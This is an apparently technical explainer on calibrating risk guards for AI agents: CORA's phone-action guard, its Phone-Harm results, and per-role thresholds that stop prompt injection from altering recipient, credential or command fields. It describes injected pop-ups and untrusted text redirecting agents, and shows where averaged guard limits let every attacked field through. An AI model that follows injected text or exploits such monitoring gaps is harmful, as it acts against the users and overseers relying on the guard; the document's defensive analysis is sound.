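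### How CORA guards the phone

A phone agent uses what is on the screen to propose one step at a time, such as a tap, a swipe or typed text. Before the agent acts, a model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the recent steps, the screen and the action itself. It has to score the action and not just the screen, because the same screen can show both "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". Feng and colleagues trained the Guardian on 1,588 labelled steps and gave the harmful ones three times the weight of the others.

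If the score is at or below the threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and chooses whether to ask the user for confirmation, make the agent reconsider or abort. Both models treat the user's goal as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up can't replace the goal with its own instructions.

### The formula and its proof

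Let s be an action's risk score and τ the threshold. The loss L(τ) is 1 if the action is harmful and s is at most τ, and 0 otherwise. A harmful action that the system defers costs nothing, and so does a harmless one that it executes. With n labelled calibration actions and a risk budget α, the system uses the largest τ for which

(L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The sum counts the harmful calibration actions that the system would have executed at τ. The extra 1 counts the next action as if it were harmful and executed. If no threshold passes, the system executes nothing.

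The proof comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. They write it for a loss that falls as the control setting rises, and here it is turned round to fit a loss that rises with the threshold:

1. Imagine someone who already knows whether the next action is harmful. This person picks τ*, the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 actions is at most α.
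2. The next action's loss is at most 1, so the formula's left-hand side is never smaller than that average. Any threshold that passes the formula also passes this person's test, and the calibrated threshold is at most τ*.
3. The loss never falls as the threshold rises, so the next action's loss at the calibrated threshold is at most its loss at τ*.
4. The choice of τ* depends on the n + 1 actions as a group and not on their order. If they are exchangeable, the next action is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss at τ* is the group's average, which is at most α.

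The proof works for any loss with an upper limit B if B replaces the extra 1. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the right answer, the formula gives the marginal version of the KnowNo quantile.

Feng and colleagues give a shorter proof that omits the third step. They apply exchangeability directly to the calibrated threshold, which depends on only n of the n + 1 actions. Their conclusion is correct because their loss rises with the threshold, but for other losses the shortcut can lead to certifying a threshold that lets harm exceed the budget.

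### How many labelled actions a budget needs

The table gives the largest number of harmful calibration actions that the system may execute.

| Calibration actions | Budget 5% | Budget 1% | Budget 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3 | no threshold passes | no threshold passes |
| 99 | 4 | 0 | no threshold passes |
| 1,000 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 499 | 99 | 9 |

With 1,000 calibration actions and a 1% budget, 9 harmful executions give (9 + 1)/1,001, just under 1%, and 10 would give 1.1%. With 99 actions, the 1 added to the numerator uses the whole budget, so the threshold has to stay below the score of the least suspicious harmful action. With 98, the fraction is at least 1/99, or 1.01%, which is over budget even if no calibration action was harmful. The smallest budget the method can certify is therefore 1/(n + 1), so a budget of one harmful action in a million requires 999,999 labelled actions.

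Meeting this minimum doesn't protect every user. If 2% of an agent's proposals are harmful and many phone owners each calibrate on 99 actions, about 13.5% of the owners will have no harmful action in their calibration sets. The formula then sets their thresholds as high as possible, so their phones execute every proposal and their harm rate is 2%, twice the budget. The marginal guarantee still holds because the other owners' stricter thresholds bring the average down to 1%.

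The formula is only slightly more cautious than necessary. If the budget is low enough to matter and the scores vary smoothly, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the program missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so nearly half of the splits probably exceeded 10%.

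Reducing the number of model calls used for calibration can raise the smallest harm budget that can be certified. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loss to factual errors in language models' answers. Its method reduces model calls by grouping the calibration cases into batches and resampling within each one. But the correction then depends on the number of batches instead of the number of cases. With 1,000 cases in 50 batches, the method can't certify a budget below 1/51, or about 2%.

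### A share of proposals or a share of executed actions

Feng and colleagues write that setting α to 0.01 ensures that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". That describes selective risk, the share of executed actions that are harmful, but their formula limits the acted-and-wrong rate, the share of all proposals that are both executed and harmful. With a 1% budget, an agent that executes 200 of 1,000 proposals may carry out 10 harmful actions, which is 5% of those it executes. In general, the formula limits selective risk only to α divided by the acting rate. Pang and colleagues describe the acted-and-wrong rate more accurately, as "acted-while-unfactual" exposure.

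CORA's results show the difference. Feng and colleagues used a 5% budget when they tested its components. On the harmful tasks in their benchmark, CORA's acted-and-wrong rate was 4.37%, but they report that 5.34% of the executed steps were harmful. If the 5% budget also applied to those tasks, CORA met the limit in the formula but exceeded the one in the text.

Changing the formula to match the wording is hard. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adds α to each score in the selective-risk scoring described earlier, so a correct executed action scores 0, a deferred one α and a wrong executed one 1. But a stricter threshold can defer a correct action and raise its score from 0 to α, so the third step of the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed in 2022 that in such cases the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget.

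Their exact repair replaces each action's loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. For selective risk, this forces the agent to ask every time. Each correct action would be deferred at some stricter threshold, which raises its loss to α. The average loss is then at least α, and the allowance for the next action pushes it above α. A less cautious repair makes the same change to the average loss instead of to each action's loss, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large calibration sets.

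Angelopoulos instead measures how much the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration case. If removing one case hardly changes the choice, the plain rule exceeds its budget by only a small amount β, which the user can subtract from α in advance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimate of β was 0.006. Subtracting it raised accuracy on accepted images from slightly below 90% to slightly above. A correction of 0.6 percentage points is small against a 10% error limit, but it would take up more than half of a 1% harm budget. The estimate of β comes from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof of its reliability to future work.

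### Results on Phone-Harm

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, Phone-Harm, has 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks are split equally among three types: the user asks for something harmful, text on the screen tries to redirect the agent, or the agent may make a harmful mistake on a harmless request. A language model judged whether each step was harmful. For two of the three types, it was instructed to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient, so the harm rates may be somewhat too low.

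CORA guards AutoGLM, an open phone agent. The table gives results on the 150 harmful tasks for CORA, four unguarded agents, and three simpler ways of guarding AutoGLM.

| System | Harmful executions, share of all steps | Harmful share of executed steps, as reported | "Goal achievement" | "Over-intervention" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.40% | 0.34% | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.84% | 0.58% | 43.3% | 7.7% |
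| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 11.82% | 54.6% | 7.7% |
| AutoGLM, no guard | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.4% | 1.6% |
| AutoGLM, safety prompt | 4.30% | 7.51% | 45.5% | 3.9% |
| AutoGLM, keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| AutoGLM, second model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.5% | 3.9% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.8% | 19.2% |

CORA had a higher harm rate than the unguarded agent, 4.37% against 3.58%, but also higher goal achievement, 79.8% against 44.4%. The appendix defines goal achievement as the share of steps the system executes, so it measures the acting rate, not whether the user got what they wanted. CORA executed more steps, and a smaller share of its executed steps was harmful. Over-intervention is the share of steps sent to the Diagnostician, so on these tasks it includes justified stops.

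Some of these figures can't be right as defined. The harmful share of executed steps can't be smaller than the harmful share of all steps, yet it is for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the keyword rules. The keyword rules can only block AutoGLM's actions, but their reported harm rate is nearly seven times that of AutoGLM alone. The rows may come from separate runs in which the agents encountered different screens. A difference of less than a percentage point between two rows is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

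On the harmless tasks, CORA sent only 0.42% of steps to the Diagnostician. When Feng and colleagues pool the two halves, CORA's harm rate falls to 2.19%, but only because the harmless half contains no harmful steps.

False alarms were much more common on MobileRisk, a public benchmark of recorded phone sessions. CORA flagged 76.5% of the unsafe cases and 53.9% of the safe ones, compared with 44.1% and 26.5% for unguarded AutoGLM. Feng and colleagues emphasise CORA's F1 score, which was the highest at 66.4%, against 19.1% for the critic model. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct. It also depends on how common unsafe cases are, and the published rates imply that half the cases were unsafe in CORA's row and about one in twenty in the critic's, so the two scores are not comparable.

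Only one test measured whether the agent finished its tasks. On 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone use, AutoGLM completed 6 alone and 8 with CORA, while GPT-5 completed 11. The two extra tasks could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the guard made the agent less capable. The guard added less than a second to an average step of 20.5 seconds, though steps that went to the Diagnostician took 34 seconds.

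These results also do not test the guarantee, because Feng and colleagues wrote the Phone-Harm tasks separately from the calibration data, so the two are not exchangeable. They describe weights that adjust the threshold when the mix of apps changes, which the section on changing data covers. A limit per step is also not a limit per task, as the robot arm example discusses.

### Harm after the guard has stopped an action

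The component tests used 1,075 held-out actions, a 5% harm budget and a calibrated threshold of 0.952. In one test, the system executed 89.95% of the actions, and 2.42% of all actions were harmful and executed. In the test of the Diagnostician, the system executed 93.30% of the actions, and 5.67% of all actions were harmful and executed, which is over the budget.

Converted into counts, the Diagnostician test has 36 more executed actions and 35 more harmful ones. Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the extra actions may be ones that the Guardian stopped and the Diagnostician then let through. Nearly all of them would be harmful, since the Guardian had already flagged them as suspicious. If so, the guarantee held for the Guardian's decisions but failed for the phone as a whole. Like CRC-Router's guarantee for chest X-rays, the formula assumes that a deferred case never leads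 to an error.

### Dominated points and the Pareto front

A guard can do well on one of safety, helpfulness and interruption and badly on another. One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so there is no good reason to choose a dominated point. The undominated points form the Pareto front, along which improving one measure means making another worse.

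Only two of the eight systems in the Phone-Harm table are dominated when compared on harm, goal achievement and over-intervention. CORA is better than the keyword rules on all three measures, and the critic model ties with the safety prompt on harm and over-intervention but has slightly higher goal achievement. The other six systems are on the Pareto front. They include GPT-5, which achieves little and causes almost no harm, and CORA, which achieves the most and interrupts more than the other five.

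On the pooled tasks, CORA dominates only one of the unguarded agents in the sense defined here, UI-TARS-1.5, and only when interruptions don't count, although Feng and colleagues describe it as dominating the unguarded agents. Its pooled harm rate was 2.19%, against 0.20% for GPT-5, 0.42% for Gemini 3 and 1.79% for AutoGLM. The results support the claim that CORA reaches a part of the front that none of the others reach, with a much higher acting rate at a moderate harm rate. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a harmful action is for the user.

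Comparing systems on three measures also makes it easier to be on the front. A system that never acts has no harmful executions, so nothing can dominate it unless it also avoids all harm. Being on the front therefore shows only that no other tested system is better on everything.

### Choosing an operating point

A user can choose a point on the front with a harm budget, as in conformal risk control, or by weighing interruptions against harm, as in Chow's rule. The two approaches can lead to very different thresholds. These counts come from the component test in which the system stayed within its budget:

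| Threshold | Actions executed | Harmful actions executed | Sent to the Diagnostician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 | 6 | 153 |
| 0.9 | 957 | 20 | 118 |
| 0.952 (calibrated) | 967 | 26 | 108 |

Feng and colleagues argue that no fixed threshold matches the calibrated one, because the calibrated threshold has the highest acting rate and the fewest interventions. But it also has more harmful executions than the others, so it doesn't dominate them. Setting the threshold to 0.952 by hand would give the same result, without the guarantee.

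Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.952 lets ten more actions through, six of them harmful. This is worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than 1.7 times as bad as an intervention. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lets 35 more through, 14 of them harmful, which is worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than 2.5 times as bad. A user who would accept a hundred interventions to avoid one wrong payment should set the threshold well below 0.5. The formula gives the highest threshold that fits the budget, and the 5% budget was loose enough to allow 0.952. A separate budget for payments would help, and the next section covers such limits.

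It therefore makes sense to look at the whole front before choosing a budget, using separate data from the data that will certify the choice. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a guard on 1,000 labelled actions each, and every version has a true harm rate of 1%. If the results are independent, there is about a 75% chance that the best-looking version has five or fewer harmful executions, at most half the expected ten. If the developer picks that version, its luck will probably not last, and the next 1,000 actions will probably contain about ten harmful executions.

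The same problem arises when someone draws the front from the calibration set and then picks the most attractive budget on it. The proof covers a score and a budget fixed in advance. A safe procedure is to split the labelled actions, use one part to draw the front and choose the guard and budget, and run the calibration formula once on the other part. This shrinks the calibration set, so splitting 1,000 labelled actions in half doubles the smallest certifiable budget from about 0.1% to 0.2%. Feng and colleagues keep their training, calibration and test tasks apart and fix the threshold before testing on Phone-Harm.

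### Helpfulness and harmlessness in Conformal Arbitrage

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) measured a front between helpfulness and harmlessness by varying a single threshold, λ. It combines a Primary model, which scores answers for helpfulness, with a Guardian, which judges safety. If the Primary's top-scoring answer leads the runner-up by more than λ, the system uses it. Otherwise the Guardian chooses among the answers whose scores are within λ of the top. The loss is how much less safe the safest of these candidates is than the safest answer overall. Raising λ can only add candidates, so the loss never increases and conformal risk control applies.

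They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with two replies each, labeled for helpfulness and for harm severity from 0 to 3. They kept the 3,552 prompts where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 was the Primary and was instructed to ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that picks the reply with the lower severity. The table gives averages over 30 random splits, each with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. Excess severity is the chosen reply's severity minus the safer reply's.

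| Budget for excess severity | Chose the more helpful reply | Excess severity | Sent to the Guardian | Gain over random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.68 | 0% | none |
| 0.6 | 47.5% | 0.57 | 19% | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 44.3% | 0.48 | 36% | 2.8 points |
| 0.4 | 39.3% | 0.38 | 52% | 3.3 points |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 0.25 | 72% | 3.7 points |
| 0.2 | 27.0% | 0.16 | 82% | 2.8 points |
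| 0.1 | 21.4% | 0.08 | 92% | 1.5 points |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% | none |

For any pair of systems, choosing between them at random with a fixed probability can reach any point on the straight line between their results. The last column uses that line as its baseline. A threshold is useful only if it does better than the line. This one does, but by less than four percentage points of helpfulness at the same severity.

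The small gain is probably due to the Primary's score. GPT-4.1 picked the reply that the annotators found more helpful only 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance. The labels may also be noisy. The Guardian always picks the less severe reply, so it should never choose the more helpful one on these prompts. It did so 15.6% of the time, possibly because the annotators' judgement of which reply was safer did not always match their severity labels.

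Average severity stayed within the budget at every setting. Individual splits varied, with a standard deviation of 0.07 at the 0.6 budget, so about a third probably exceeded the budget. The paper's formula assumes a loss of at most 1, but severity goes up to 3. With 500 calibration prompts, the correction should be 3/501 instead of 1/501, a difference of 0.004 that is negligible for these budgets.

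Overman and Bayati also tested the method as a way to cut costs. The Primary, GPT-4.1 nano, answered 55.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, and the Guardian, GPT-4.1, answered 83.3% correctly at about 19 times the cost. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to ten percentage points, the combination got 76.6% right at about two-thirds of GPT-4.1's cost, 3.1 points better than random mixing. When they allowed a fall of 25 points, the threshold stayed within that limit but did 1.1 points worse than random mixing.

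## Tool calls with rare dangerous fields: how an average limit hides failures

CORA's guard gives each phone action one risk score, and its budget counts each action once. Agents that use other software mostly do so through tool calls, structured requests with several fields. A call that sends an email, for example, has fields for the recipient, subject, body and attachments. If the agent has just read a web page or a message from a stranger, text from that source may legitimately appear in the body, but it should not determine who receives the email.

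Attackers sometimes try to change dangerous fields through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts fields by role and sets a separate limit for each role. The main roles are targets (recipients and payment accounts), credentials, commands, and content such as the body of a message.

A field counts as violated when untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intent. A role's violation rate is the share of its fields that are violated and that the guard lets through. This is the acted-and-wrong rate within one role.

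### What an average over fields permits

Let p_r be the share of all fields that have role r, and V_r the violation rate of that role. The overall violation rate is

V = Σ p_r V_r, summing over the roles.

No term in the sum is negative, so p_r V_r is at most V. If a guard keeps V at or below α, then

V_r ≤ α / p_r.

The bound is tight, because if every violation falls on role r, p_r V_r equals V.

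Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in Rahman and colleagues' tests. At that share, 1,000 fields would include 120 targets, and a 1% overall limit would allow 10 violations. If all 10 were in target fields, the violation rate for targets would be 8.3%. For the model with the smallest share of targets, 6%, the rate for targets could reach 16.7% under the same limit. If a role's share of the fields is smaller than the limit, every field with that role can fail without exceeding it.

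The office agent in the first section was an example, since all six of its errors fell on 20 payments. Ordinary errors may be spread out, but an attacker has reason to aim at target and credential fields, so the worst case is more plausible here.

### A guard that sees only averages

One response is to tighten the overall limit. Rahman and colleagues prove that if a guard's calibration data contain only scores and average losses, the guard has to tighten the limit by the full factor p_r.

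Their proof compares two hypothetical offices where every tool call has 25 fields, three of them targets (12%). Attackers have changed exactly one field in some of the calls, always a content field in the first office and always a target in the second. The scores have the same distribution in both. For each call, the guard records the score and the share of fields that were violated and let through, which is either 0 or 1 in 25. These records are statistically identical across the two offices, so the guard treats both alike.

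If the guard's overall violation rate is 1%, its rate for targets is 0% in the first office and 8.3% in the second. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% for targets in the second office, the guard must keep its overall rate at or below 0.12%. It must meet the same limit in the first office, where nobody has tampered with a target, so it blocks content there that the owner would have allowed. Rahman and colleagues call this loss of usefulness "the price of coarseness".

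The tighter limit needs about as much labelled data as a separate 1% limit on targets. By the 1/(n + 1) floor from the previous section, a 0.12% limit requires at least 833 labelled fields, about 100 of which would be targets, and the separate limit requires at least 99 labelled targets. The tighter limit's drawback arises because violations in low-risk fields also count towards the 0.12%.

### One threshold per role

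Rahman and colleagues therefore record the role of each calibration field and run the conformal risk control formula separately for each role, each with its own budget. If a new field's score is above the threshold for its role, the guard restores the value the user gave. If the user gave none, the guard abstains or asks a person. It can leave the call's other fields unchanged.

This gives a marginal guarantee for each role. For a high-probability guarantee, they use the exact binomial limit from the image classifier example and divide δ among the roles. They don't have to divide it among the candidate thresholds as well. Let t* be the lowest threshold at which the role's true violation rate exceeds its budget, which depends on the population and not on the sample. Any unsafe threshold that calibration picks is at or above t*. Lowering a threshold can only remove violations, so the sample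 must also have passed the test at t*, and the binomial limit keeps the chance of that at or below the role's share of δ. The argument would fail for selective risk, which can rise as the threshold falls.

### Results on recorded attacks

Rahman and colleagues ran agents built on six language models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of agent tasks with planted attacks. They recorded the runs and then applied different guards to the recordings, usually over 20 random splits into calibration and test data.

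On InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini, a guard with a 10% overall limit had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but it let through every attacked target field. Attacked targets therefore made up at most 2.9% of all fields, so the guard could miss all of them and stay within its limit. A separate threshold for targets let none through.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and an overall limit of 10%, the violation rate for targets was 10.5% in one split and, in a separate analysis, averaged 5.0% over 20 splits. Both rates are far below the 83% that the bound allows when targets have a 12% share.

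The researchers also tried to protect targets with a single threshold, using four ways of weighting the losses and a 1% budget for targets. Each weighting either exceeded the budget on some models, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, or made the agents nearly useless, with one model completing 0.4% of its tasks. Separate thresholds kept the violation rate for targets between 0.0% and 0.3% on all six models. With these thresholds, the agents completed 9.4–14.9% of their tasks when the guard rejected every call with a flagged field.

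That comparison used a score no real guard could compute, because it measures how much a field overlaps with the attacker's planted goal. The same goal defines whether the field counts as violated, so the score already contains part of the answer, and Rahman and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on detector quality. Their practical score compares a field's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. It ranks a violated target above an unviolated one with probability 0.71, against 0.93 for the first score. With a 2% budget, the practical score still kept the violation rate for targets at or below 0.3% on every model.

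The next table gives averages over the six models with the practical score. An attack succeeds if it changes any high-risk field and the guard lets the change through.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, flagged calls rejected | Tasks completed, flagged values restored | Harmless fields stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One threshold, 10% overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
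| Fixed threshold on each argument, no guarantee | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Calibrated threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The calibrated thresholds stopped every attack, but they also stopped or changed nearly a third of the harmless fields. The fixed threshold stopped almost as many attacks and affected far fewer harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues also tested the same thresholds under eight changes to the models or the attacks. Across these changes, the fixed threshold met a 2% limit on targets only 61% of the time, while the calibrated thresholds met it every time.

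In the same test, fixed thresholds set separately for each role, without the conformal formula, also met the limit every time. A conformal threshold shared by all roles met it 57.5% of the time. Most of the gain therefore comes from separating the roles. These results were obtained under changed conditions, and none of them has a statistical guarantee.

All the task figures are estimates, because a recorded agent can't look for another way to finish the task after the guard blocks a call.

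### Too few credentials to certify

Credentials are the rarest dangerous fields. The calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 of them, depending on the model and the split. Averaged over the splits, the smallest budget that conformal risk control could certify ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence would take about 300 credential fields, but the data from all six models combined contain about 91.

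Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pool was large enough to certify a 1% limit for every model, and they observed no credential violations.

But the concentration bound also applies within the pool. GPT-4o's pool had about 500 calibration fields, of which 8 to 22 were credentials. If 15 of the 500 (3%) are credentials, a 1% limit on the pool allows a violation rate of up to 33% for credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe credentials as empirically controlled, not individually certified.

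### Rare attacks within a role

A role's violation rate is itself an average over attacked and untouched fields. In the AgentDojo data, attackers attacked 85–94% of the target fields, so the average was close to the rate for attacked fields. In everyday use, attacks should be much rarer. If attackers go after one target field in 1,000, a guard that lets every attack through has a violation rate of 0.1%, well within a 1% budget.

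The remedy is to calibrate on attacked fields only, so that the limit applies to the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are. The German breast-screening study did something similar when it set its lower threshold on cancers alone. Such a limit, if set at 1%, needs at least 99 labelled attacks on the role. The guarantee also depends on future attacks resembling those, which attackers will try to prevent.

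The certificate also covers only the values in the fields, not errors such as choosing the wrong tool, leaving out a necessary call, making calls in a harmful order, or putting confidential information in the body of an email to the right person. The tests counted every field as a separate case, but several fields of the same role in one run may go wrong together. If they do, the calibration set holds less information than its size suggests.

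### Per-class calibration

In 2003, before language-model agents existed, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues described calibrating each category separately, which they called Mondrian calibration. When the category is known in advance, as a field's role is, the system looks up that category's threshold.

Often the system must predict the category itself, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. It keeps "fraud" as a possible answer if the fraud score passes the threshold calibrated on known frauds, and keeps "not fraud" if the other score passes the threshold calibrated on legitimate payments. If the payment is fraudulent, its fraud score is exchangeable with those of the known frauds, so the system keeps "fraud" with at least the promised probability. If the system keeps both answers or neither, it asks a person.

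Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class. They tested seven kinds of classifier on 15 public datasets where one class is less common, with a target that 90% of prediction sets contain the right answer. For the less common class, an average of only 30.5% of sets did so with a single threshold, compared with 92.2% with a threshold for each class.

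The concentration bound explains the size of the gap. In a dataset of sensor readings from Scania trucks, 1.7% of cases are component failures. A 10% error allowance is nearly six times that share, so a system can miss every failure and still meet its target. Gradient-boosted models covered 0.8% of the failures with one threshold and 89.8% with per-class thresholds. In a dataset of credit-card customers, 22.1% defaulted, so a system with the same allowance can miss at most 45% of them. The system missed 42%, so defaulters accounted for almost all of the allowed errors.

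Per-class thresholds sent 38.3% of cases to a person, compared with 12.5% for the single threshold. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review. The study set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and of a missed rare case at 10. The average cost per case was 0.143 for per-class thresholds and 0.340 for a cost-based threshold that never asks, but these figures appear to leave out the cost of reviews. If so, the advantage disappears once a review costs about half as much as a false alarm. Singh and colleagues report a 39% lower cost at that review cost for a variant of their method, but they compare it with a cost of 0.510 for the rule that never asks, and that rule's cost should not change with the cost of a review.

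Thresholds for rare classes also vary more between calibration sets. With 30 calibration cases from the rare class and a 90% coverage target, about one calibration set in twenty gives that class a true coverage below 80%. Singh and colleagues advise combining similar classes or smoothing the scores when there are fewer than 50 cases.

### Fourteen rules for a passport photo

A photo for an identity document has to satisfy many rules, such as no sunglasses, open eyes and an even background. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) tested 14 of these rules on computer-generated faces. For each rule, a small classifier used the output of an existing checking program to judge the photo. The system could then accept the photo, reject it or ask for a new one.

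With one threshold per rule and a 90% target, overall set coverage was about 90%. But for photos that broke a rule, average coverage over ten random splits was as low as 37%. That was for the posterisation rule, which concerns smooth shading turning into flat bands of colour. With separate thresholds for compliant and non-compliant photos, average coverage for non-compliant photos was between 89% and 92% on all 14 rules.

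Ordinary abstention rules without a guarantee did as well or better on other measures. Per-class calibration wrongly flagged 3.9% of compliant cases and asked for a retake in 10.4% of all decisions. A two-threshold rule tuned on the calibration data wrongly flagged 1.5% and asked for a retake in 7.3%. The two-threshold rule passed 4.8% of violations as compliant, against 3.9% for per-class calibration. Unlike these rules, per-class calibration lets an issuing authority set a limit on missed violations in advance.

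Meeting an error limit on each rule doesn't guarantee the same limit for the whole photo. Only 27% of photos had the right answer in all 14 sets. To bring this above 90%, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova divided the 10% error allowance among the 14 rules, which raised the target for each rule to 99.3%. Per-class calibration needs at least 139 examples of a violation to certify that target, and most rules had far fewer. The system then had to keep "violation" in almost every set, and it requested a retake of every photo. With one threshold per rule, it requested a retake of 96%.

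Limiting the chance of accepting a bad photo requires no such correction. The system accepts a photo only if all 14 sets contain just "compliant". A photo that breaks one rule gets through only if the set for that rule wrongly excludes "violation", and per-class calibration limits the chance of that to 10%. Similarly, an owner who wants every field of a tool call to be right needs the stricter joint limit, but one who wants to catch a change to a particular field needs only the limit for that field's role.

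The study couldn't measure how often the system would accept a good photo, because every photo in its scope broke exactly one rule. The closest were 69 photos that met all 14 rules but showed the head too large, and the system accepted none of them.

### Why no method can promise a rate for every case

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts a range, such as 10–15 mmHg, for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for everyone under 25, so a patient may still want to know whether they are right for 95% of people like her.

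The strongest remedy would be a 95% guarantee for each exact combination of age, symptoms and history. Vovk proved, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, that without assumptions about the data, any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient.

The data can't rule out a local exception. Suppose the system has learned from 1,000 patients, none of whom had exactly the new patient's measurements. Now imagine a second population that is identical except that people whose measurements are extremely close to hers respond to the drug in a completely different way. If that group is small enough, a sample of 1,000 almost certainly contains nobody from it, so the system gives her the same range in both populations. A guarantee that holds for every population must hold in the second, so her range has to include the different response at least 95% of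 the time. That response could be anything, so the range has to include nearly everything.

The same argument applies to a deference threshold. In the second population, the system might always be wrong about this case. To keep the acted-and-wrong rate for the case at 1%, the system could act on it at most 1% of the time. The same limit applies to every other case. The argument doesn't apply to cases that recur exactly, because a system can calibrate on the repeats.

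Assuming that similar patients respond similarly rules out the second population. Methods that rely on such an assumption converge to a case-by-case guarantee as the data grow, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists related impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome of a particular kind of case. It also lists a later method that regains an approximate guarantee by assuming a particular form for the scores.

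Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A system can meet it by limiting its overall error rate to 0.5%, because even if all the errors fell on one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. This method uses the concentration bound in reverse, working from the group limit to the overall limit, and it produces very wide ranges.

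Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size. Rahman and colleagues' guard had to shrink its budget because it had no access to the roles. Here the system has access to every feature of every patient, but it still has to shrink its budget because no one has specified which groups matter.

Protecting only some groups helps if the collection of groups is simple enough. Barber and colleagues measure its complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can split in every possible way. If the groups consist of all cases within some distance of a given one, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. When the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled cases, no method improves on the strict overall limit. With 500 labelled cases, distance-based groups reach that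 point at 1,001 features. Language models commonly represent a text by thousands of numbers, so with that many labelled cases, a guarantee for "cases similar to this one" would be no better than the strict overall limit.

### Groups named in advance

Mondrian calibration provides a guarantee for each group on a short list when the groups don't overlap. Overlapping groups are harder to handle. For example, an office may care about payments above £10,000, payments to new suppliers and payments requested by email, and one payment can belong to all three groups. Mondrian calibration would have to split the payments into eight combinations, some with hardly any cases.

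Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead set each case's threshold by adding a base value and an adjustment for each group the case belongs to. They fit these values by minimizing a penalty of 1 − α for each unit a score is above its threshold and α for each unit it is below. If a share a of a group's scores are above their thresholds, raising that group's adjustment slightly reduces the penalty in proportion to (1 − α)a and increases it in proportion to α(1 − a). At the best fit these two effects are equal, which means a = α. The fit therefore gives every group the target error rate α, even when groups overlap.

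The fit also includes the new case. Its score is unknown, so the method accounts for every value the score could have. Because the method treats the new case exactly like the calibration cases, exchangeability gives it the same chance of being above its threshold as the others in its group. In simulations, leaving the new case out of the fit made coverage fall clearly short when there was one group for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

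For every group G on the list, set coverage is at least 1 − α. If the scores vary smoothly, it is also at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of G).

If all payments count as a fourth group, then with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage for a group with a 12% share lies between 90% and 93.3%. For a group with a 1% share, the upper limit is above 100%. The lower limit still holds, but the system may be meeting it by keeping every possible answer and asking each time.

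Like KnowNo's guarantee, this one doesn't limit selective risk. The groups must also be defined by features that are visible before the decision, such as whether a payment goes to a new supplier. "Fields that an attacker has changed" can't be a group, because the change isn't visible at that point.

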